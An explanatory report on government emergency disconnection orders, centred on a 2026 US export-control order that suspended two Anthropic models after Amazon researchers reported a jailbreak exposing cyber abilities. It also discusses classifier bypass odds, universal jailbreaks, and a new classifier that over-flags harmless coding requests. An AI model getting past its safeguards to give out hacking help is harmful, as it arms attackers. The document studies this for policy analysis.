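# Precedents for government-ordered emergency disconnection of widely deployed software and AI models

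## What an emergency disconnection order does

An emergency disconnection order is a government instruction, effective within hours or days, to stop using, selling or serving a product that people already use. Regulators issue such orders for aircraft, medicines, vehicles and network software. Emergency disconnection became a practical issue for artificial intelligence on 12 June 2026, when a US export-control order led the AI developer Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both were frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

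By the autumn of 2026, US lawmakers were proposing "kill switches" for AI. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) objects that the proposals concentrate on who decides to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. Orders for other products offer a guide, because their drafters had to address such questions in writing. Each order has an addressee (the party it binds), a required act, a legal authority, a deadline, some proof of compliance and, usually, a restoration condition (what someone must do or show before the product may return).

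### The parts of an order

CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* (2024), issued on 31 January by the US cybersecurity agency, required civilian federal agencies to disconnect every copy of Ivanti Connect Secure and Ivanti Policy Secure by 11:59 pm on Friday 2 February. Attackers were breaking into networks through these two products, which control access to an organisation's network, and some had found ways round the earlier mitigations. CISA acted under a statute that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security direct an agency "to take any lawful action" on an information system under substantial threat. To show that they had complied, agencies had to file a status report by the following Monday and another by 1 March. Before reconnecting a device, they had to reset it to factory settings, rebuild it, upgrade it to a supported version, and replace the certificates, keys and passwords it might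 have exposed.

How far an order reaches depends on whom it addresses. CISA's direction bound users, but only some of them. The statute exempts national security systems, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and private companies running the same Ivanti device had no duty to disconnect it. The direction could still apply to some companies through their government work. In its *Supplemental Direction v2* (2024), FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, told providers holding federal information that the directive covered them.

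An order can also bind the seller rather than the users. In June 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and, after a grace period, from updating copies already installed. People who kept the software faced no legal penalty but took on the security risk, according to BIS's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). The ban still put pressure on users because antivirus software soon loses its value without updates, whereas a product that needs no updates would have kept working.

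Besides disconnecting a product or ceasing to sell it, the recipient of an order may have to stop serving it, as Anthropic did, or go back to an earlier version. On 28 November 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), following its European counterpart EASA, sent an emergency order to operators of Airbus A320-family aircraft after one aircraft pitched down without any command from its pilots. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) required operators to replace or modify a flight-control computer, and EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) specifies the version they had to install. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that on newer aircraft the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most; older aircraft needed new hardware. Rolling back is the least disruptive of these measures, but it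 requires a sound earlier version that still works on the machine.

The harshest measure an order can require is destruction. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* from the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, gave the photo-app company Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed, even in part, from its app users' biometric data. It made no provision for restoring them. This was a settlement, not an emergency order, but it is useful here because it covers both the data and what the company built from it.

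When an agency issues an order quickly, it has usually taken a legal shortcut. US agencies normally publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, but they may skip that step for "good cause". The FAA did so, reasoning that a faulty computer could move the elevator hard enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. It sent the order directly to known US owners and operators, and the order bound them when they received it. The published version took effect for everyone else on 6 January 2026. By contrast, BIS acted against Kaspersky after a lengthy investigation and let updates continue for another 101 days.

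Deadlines also differ in form. CISA set an exact time, while the FAA required operators to act before further flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place of repair. The FAA's type of deadline is partly self-enforcing, since an airline that has not made the repair can comply by keeping the aircraft on the ground.

Proof of compliance is often the weakest part of these orders. CISA and the FTC both relon the recipients' own reports, and Everalbum had to swear to its report under penalty of perjury. Outsiders can't easily see whether an agency has unplugged a device or a company has erased a file. A public online service is easier to check, because any customer can send it a request and see whether it responds. But that test wouldn't show whether the developer's own staff were still using the model.

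### Two intervals

The compliance interval runs from the order until the addressee has done what it requires. The return interval runs from then until the product is back in use. The distinction matters because the danger that prompted the order continues during the compliance interval, while the harm from doing without the product grows during the return interval.

A deadline gives only an upper limit on the compliance interval, and only for addressees who met it. For the Ivanti devices, that limit was about two days. The return interval had no fixed length. An agency could reconnect a device as soon as it had rebuilt it, but CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* (2024), issued nine days after the order to disconnect, also provided for agencies that did not intend to bring the products back, and for them the return interval has no end. An A320 that needed the repair could be back in service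 the same day if the parts were available, since the FAA estimated the labour at three work-hours. Fable 5, the more widely available of Anthropic's two models, went offline on the day of the order and came back 19 days later, by the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### How a frontier model reaches its users

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model, so an order has to reach the people who control the machines. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from a Georgetown University research centre, calls the party with technical control over a shutdown the "intervention owner" and warns that it may not be the developer. According to the explainer, a shutdown can be narrow or broad at almost any level, from one chip to a whole data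 centre.

The simplest way for a model to reach users is through the developer's own service. People use an app or a website, and other companies' programs send requests through an API (an interface for software). The model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can shut off this access without anyone else's help.

Cloud companies also resell models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offered Fable 5 both through a platform that Anthropic operates and through AWS's own service, Amazon Bedrock. On Bedrock, AWS runs each model in accounts that the model's developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights of a model served over an API never leave Anthropic's servers. That may be true of Anthropic's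 own service, but AWS's description suggests it is not true of Bedrock, where AWS controls access. Anthropic therefore had to ask AWS to revoke access in June 2026, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

A disconnection order also affects products that other companies build on a model. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, lets users choose among several models. GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to ten versions of the product, including a website, phone apps and plug-ins for code editors. Three days later it withdrew the model from all of them but kept the other Claude models available. Users of a product that depends on a single model would have no other model to switch to.

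In all these cases, users have access to a hosted model, which runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, so nobody else needs a copy. In a private installation, a customer such as a bank or a ministry runs the model on its own machines under a contract with the developer. Unless the software can be shut down remotely, the order must bind the customer or rely on the customer's goodwill.

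The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, including 441,895 labeled for text generation (*Spanner*, 2026). A government can order a repository to take down a model's page, which stops new downloads from that page, but copies already on users' disks will still run.

### Derivatives

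A derivative is a model that someone makes from another model. The annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and then trained them further, compressed them or merged them with others. Borrowing only the design or the code did not count. The definition here is wider, because it includes models that learn from another model's answers. Some plain, invented examples show the range:

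- Fine-tuning: a hospital downloads a model and trains it further on its own discharge letters, which changes the weights.
- Adapter: the hospital leaves the weights alone and trains a small add-on file, which works only together with the original.
- Quantization: a hobbyist stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, so that a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to 3.5 and fits on a laptop.
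- Merging: a developer averages the weights of two fine-tuned versions of one model, one good at programming and the other at Japanese.
- Distillation: a start-up puts 100,000 questions to a hosted model and trains a smaller model on the answers.

Distillation does not require access to a model's weights, so a hosted model can have derivatives that its developer has never seen, even if the developer has never released the weights.

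An open-weight model can have many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one of its examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations, so an order that named only IBM's model would cover one model in 147. Eighteen of the derivatives came directly from IBM's model (5 fine-tuned versions and 13 quantized ones), and the other 128 descend from two of the fine-tuned versions.

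To cover the remaining derivatives, officials would have to define what counts as a derivative, and someone would then have to find them all. Uploaders don't have to name the model theirs was built from. *modelDNA* (2026), citing an earlier mapping project, reports that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Tracing the origins of those models requires testing their weights.

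### What each kind of evidence can establish

Most of what is known about these orders comes from the orders themselves, agency notices, company statements and news reports. These records are good evidence of who ordered what, when and on what stated grounds, but weaker evidence of how serious the danger was, since most were written by those who gave the order or had to obey it.

A compliance audit checks whether recipients did what the order required. CISA committed to producing something close to one, a report on the status of all agencies by 1 June 2024, though it would naturally have started from the agencies' own filings. An inspector could get stronger evidence by scanning federal networks for devices that were still connected. Even a perfect audit would not show whether disconnection had prevented any break-ins.

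The best evidence on the effects of losing a product comes from natural experiments, in which researchers compare people affected by an outside event, such as a ban, with people who were not. If one country blocks a chatbot and its neighbour does not, researchers can track programmers' output in both countries before and after the block. The comparison works only if output in the two countries would have changed similarly without the block. A worldwide shutdown is much harder to study this way because it leaves no users of the product unaffected.

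Technical tests answer narrower questions: whether a patch closes a hole, whether a new safeguard stops a known jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards), or whether one model descends from another. These tests can be wrong, and someone must choose which kind of error to tolerate. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as worse than a missed match, which is sensible in a dispute over credit. A regulator looking for copies of a dangerous model might well consider a missed match worse.

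Legal texts set out what an official may order, against whom and by what procedure, but they don't settle how officials will interpret them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The June 2026 order nevertheless treated remote access to a model as a controlled release. Anyone relying on the opinions alone would probably have concluded that the Commerce Department had no power to control such access.

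Whether an order did more good than harm is a harder question, and a case record cannot answer it alone. Let p₀ be the probability of the feared harm without the order, p₁ the probability with it, L the size of the loss and C the full cost of withdrawal. The order was worth giving if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

The probability of disaster without the order, p₀, can't be observed once the order is issued, because the order changes the course of events. The probability with the order, p₁, is not zero, because some users don't comply and others switch to substitutes that have their own dangers. If no disaster follows, we can't tell from that alone whether the order prevented one or none would have happened anyway.

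The A320 order shows that even a good official record contains little of this information. The FAA described one incident and a preliminary finding that the computer was a possible contributing factor, but it did not estimate the chance of a crash. It counted 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need work costing $255 each in labour, or $140,250 in total. That total excludes parts, for which the FAA had no usable price data, and delayed and cancelled flights. If a crash would cost $1 billion and labour were the only expense, the order would pay for itself by cutting the probability of a crash by about 0.014 percentage points. If parts and disruption raised the total to $100 million, it would have to cut the probability by 10 percentage points.

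## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations for defensive security work. These organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had started in April with an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic considered that earlier model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and wanted the firms behind important systems to fix their own flaws first.

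Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and Glasswing became another source of distrust. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The article also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026).

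### From jailbreak report to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models, found a jailbreak within days of the release. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

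On Friday 12 June officials pressed Anthropic by phone to fix the jailbreak or take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that it would need a licence "until further notice" for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to any destination or any foreign person. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times.

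Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, but not Americans. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone worldwide because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service can estimate a user's country from an internet address, but not the user's citizenship. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., so compliance took a little over four and a half hours.

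### The 90-minute deadline

Many accounts of that Friday mention a 90-minute deadline, but they link it to different events. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply after the letter. Spencer Fane is the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, so it had a reason to stress how abrupt the order was. Its version also fits the timeline poorly, since 90 minutes from 5:21 p.m. is 6:51 p.m., about three hours before users lost access.

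News reports point instead to a phone call earlier in the day. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A source close to the company gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, in which the demand covered only Fable 5. On this timeline, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still running, and the letter came almost three hours later.

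Fortune (2026) and The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report, also mention the 90 minutes, but each relies on someone close to Anthropic, so neither is independent confirmation. A government official told Axios, more vaguely, that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to withdraw the model. That supports the claim of a demand but not of a time limit, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the demand came in the initial call at 1 p.m. The 90-minute limit was most likely an ultimatum given by telephone before the written order. The order seems to have had no grace period, since Anthropic described it as taking effect immediately.

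### How serious the jailbreak was

Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and officials believed that Amazon had bypassed the safeguards. They told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One source told Axios that the government would not have acted if the company had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. People close to Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given it no details to work with.

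In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company added in a 30 June post that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

In that later post, Anthropic also reported that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep this particular capability from an attacker, who could have used Kimi instead. In the earlier inequality, p₁ would be close to p₀.

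The comparison has limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product during a dispute and did not report how many attempts or how much guidance each model needed. It also covers only the technique that Amazon reported. A broader bypass, which Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, would expose much more than a few old bugs because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model. Anthropic reported that no one had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, but it expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks for AI models.

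Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic about Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents, since the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no similar threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The experts and the official could both be right, because weaker models may match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report without matching what Mythos 5 can do in general.

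Public evidence suggests that the reported technique gave attackers little they did not already have. The case for the order therefore depends on how likely it was that someone would soon find a more dangerous one, and officials have not published an estimate of that likelihood.

### The authority Commerce claimed

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show new models to the government. As Spencer Fane notes, the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department turned to export-control law instead.

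The Export Administration Regulations govern what US companies may send abroad, often through a list of controlled items. Without using the list, BIS can send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a named kind of transaction. The requirement binds that company at once, with no prior public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concern dealings with particular counterparties, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreign person.

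He cited two legal provisions. One is 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia or certain other countries. The regulation defines that phrase narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing specified military items to support a military intelligence body like Russia's GRU. The definition would cover Chinese military intelligence using Fable 5 to develop one of those items, but not a criminal using it to break into a bank.

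The order required a licence for every foreign person, including those with no link to military intelligence. It would have stopped a nurse in Portugal from using Fable 5 to draft a letter. The best defence of this breadth is that an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in any country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for responding with a licence requirement this broad.

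Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but under the same regulation BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and directs the Secretary of Commerce to control certain technologies, including through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That describes an is-informed letter almost exactly. The passage lists no countries, so it supports a worldwide order better than the military-intelligence rule does. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

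However, it applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, sets up a regular process for several federal departments to identify emerging technologies essential to national security, which must include a notice and comment period. Commerce could argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comment. But the wording suggests that the technology must be identified first, and that only the choice of control can be quick.

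Even if both provisions apply, they cover only exports, re-exports and transfers. To reach foreign nationals in the United States, Lutnick relied on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on US soil as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled chip designs to an Iranian colleague in California counts as exporting them to Iran. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

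### Whether remote access is an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, the text goes to a server, which sends back an answer but not the model's weights or code. The legal dispute is over whether anything in that exchange is an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had considered similar questions three times. In an opinion on renting out computing power over the internet, BIS (2009) concluded that the service was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It added that the provider need not ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic could not check in June 2026. Under the opinion, a provider still needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

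The 2011 opinion concerned foreign technicians who maintain a cloud company's servers. Their work was not a deemed export of the customers' data, but Learn Export Compliance notes that their access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence. The 2014 opinion, which came closest to Anthropic's situation, concerned people who use software on a US server without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found "no export of software" but allowed that there "may be export of technology in this context".

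Those opinions are less binding than a regulation. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes them as fact-specific and never intended to cover every cloud service. Still, companies had relied on them for years, and BIS had left them on its website.

The regulation's wording also counts against Commerce. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and computers run it as object code, which people mostly can't. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export, but expressly excludes object code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares object code with Fable 5's answers. Someone who has a program's object code can, with a lot of work, reconstruct something like its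 source code, yet handing over the object code is not a deemed export. A Fable 5 user has only the answers, which are much less to work with. The analogy helps foreign users inside the United States most, because the exclusion doesn't apply to sending object code abroad. For users abroad, Commerce would have to show that some item left the country.

Commerce could argue that access to a hosted model does release technology, because it allows distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities by systematic querying. On this view, access to a model gradually gives away its technology. Against this, Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS wrote that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Distillation also takes many queries, so the argument would support limits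 on volume or bans on suspected copiers better than a ban on a person asking a single question. It would also apply to almost any hosted model.

A narrower theory treats the models' answers as the export. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the 2014 opinion's remark about exports of technology permits that reading. But Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than a category of dangerous answers, and Mayer Brown notes that he identified no controlled items for which the models were needed.

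Commerce has a stronger case with the weights. Someone who receives them has the model, so giving a foreign employee direct access to them looks much more like an ordinary release of technology. If a cloud reseller kept a copy in a data centre abroad, sending it there would literally transmit it out of the country. An order limited to the weights would have affected some of Anthropic's staff and perhaps its resellers, but not someone chatting with Fable 5 on a phone.

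The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by letting BIS control a foreign person's use of US-controlled items over a network. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown. Dave McCormick, one of its Senate sponsors, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI on advanced US chips remotely. His remark was about chips, and legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has, but it is still awkward for Commerce to claim a power that supporters of stricter controls thought it lacked.

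Together, these texts make the order's central claim doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Rozenshtein called the framework at least plausible on its face, though he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter's text. Anthropic complied before the question was settled. It faced criminal penalties that evening and had good reason to comply first and argue later, so doubts about the order's legal basis did not delay its effect.

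### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Those people could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover, so most lost their best option rather than the whole service. The loss was greater for companies that had begun to build on Fable 5. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion LegalTech, a US start-up that makes software for drafting and managing court cases, was integrating the model into its products and had developers working from Canada.

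Such customers got little help from their contracts. The law firm Spencer Fane observes that suppliers usually compensate for short outages with service credits, while customers may be able to terminate a contract if a service is unavailable for a long time. The 18-day suspension fell between the two. The firm recommends that future contracts expressly cover government orders, including how quickly the supplier must move customers to another model.

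Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but the company promised only to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". People who used the model through those platforms waited more than 19 days for it to return, longer than Anthropic's direct customers.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed access to its models. Rozenshtein warned that even a control on the weights alone could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem that worried the government. Commerce lifted the restriction on the foreign employees' use of Mythos 5 two weeks later.

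Allied governments and foreign companies lost a tool they had only just begun to use. The European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models and said it was assessing what the order meant for its citizens. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss". Helen Toner, who directs a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, told the Financial Times that the order came just when allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. These accounts include no count of the vulnerabilities left unrepaired, so the order's harm to security is as uncertain as its benefit. The political effect was clearer, as some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI, according to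 Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Other developers also noticed the order. On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. The administration had asked for this limit, and OpenAI agreed without a letter requiring it.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers and that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

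The order was not addressed to Legion, so Legion had to show that the government, not Anthropic, had caused its loss. Legion stressed in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied only under threat of enforcement. That point would have mattered because Lutnick's order did not forbid Anthropic from serving a US company's American staff. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The judge therefore never had to decide what caused the loss, and no court ruled on whether remote access is an export.

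On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve similar questions and requested answers by 26 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process, and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and who could decide to restore access and by what criteria.

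Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered some questions about the order at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce. He also said that an is-informed letter did not require the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does (S&P Global, 2026). He may well be right about licence applications, but his answer does not settle what the four members had asked, which was whether Commerce had first identified the models as an emerging technology through the separate process in section 4817(a).

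Kessler also told the committee that, because of this precedent, developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they stay out of the voluntary scheme. That makes the scheme much less voluntary than the executive order's wording suggests.

### The terms of return

Lutnick's first letter set no condition for restoring access apart from the licence procedure, so the two sides had to negotiate one. A US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute. According to other press accounts, summarised by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded safeguards that no one could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Anthropic's technical staff and its co-founder Tom Brown took part in the talks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role, which reduced friction, according to *Anthropic's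 Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to provide it without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. This order makes sense if the government trusted a short list of known users more than safeguards that had to work against anyone. The partial return also shows that a developer can restore a hosted model to selected users once it has a list of them, which Anthropic did not have on the evening of 12 June.

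Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic trained it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, which it blocks in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

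A 99 percent block rate offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic also monitors for repeated misuse. Anthropic says the answers that do get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The government accepted a safeguard that users can sometimes bypass, although officials had reportedly demanded more.

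Since its return, Fable 5 has been slightly worse for some ordinary users because the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not published how much more often. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to find the bug in a login page may now get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

According to Sobhan's account of Lutnick's 30 June letter, Anthropic also promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic made more specific promises in its own post. It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

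It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's test results, the jailbreak that led to the order would score low on the first measure.

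Lutnick kept Commerce's power to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for that decision and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Nobody has to warn customers before the models go offline, either.

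## Other orders that cut off AI services

Before June 2026, several governments had cut off AI services, though each did so only within one country or for one group of users. Italy ordered developers to act, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked a chatbot at the network level, and the US government told its own agencies and contractors to stop using Claude.

### Italy's orders to OpenAI and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. He acted alone under an internal rule for urgent cases, and the board ratified the order on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). He used Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets regulators limit or ban the processing of personal data.

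Ten days earlier, a data breach at ChatGPT had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, as AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists the Garante's other objections, including the inaccuracy of some personal data in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check on a service meant for people over 13.

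The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order limited the processing of data about people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy altogether.

Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI had to sort its users only by location, not nationality, so it could limit the block to Italy. But people in Italy could easily evade the block with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country. Outside Italy, ChatGPT kept running on a model whose training data was part of the dispute.

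OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April, met its board by video two days later and then asked it to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions and promised to suspend the order if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. The company had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its algorithms on personal data, and give people in Italy ways to object to that use and to correct or erase false information about themselves. It also had to ask every user in Italy for their age. The last two conditions, an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and a plan for proper age verification by 31 May, could be met after ChatGPT's return. OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. Researchers later used the interruption as a natural experiment.

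Most of these conditions were easy to check, because anyone in Italy could open the website and look for the notice and the forms. They were also modest, since a ten-year-old could pass the age gate by typing an earlier year of birth, and the list did not require OpenAI to delete or retrain its model. But OpenAI knew within 12 days exactly what it had to do, and could do all of it. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic reportedly faced a demand for safeguards that no one could bypass.

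The Garante let ChatGPT return before deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. It decided that on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the urgent order.

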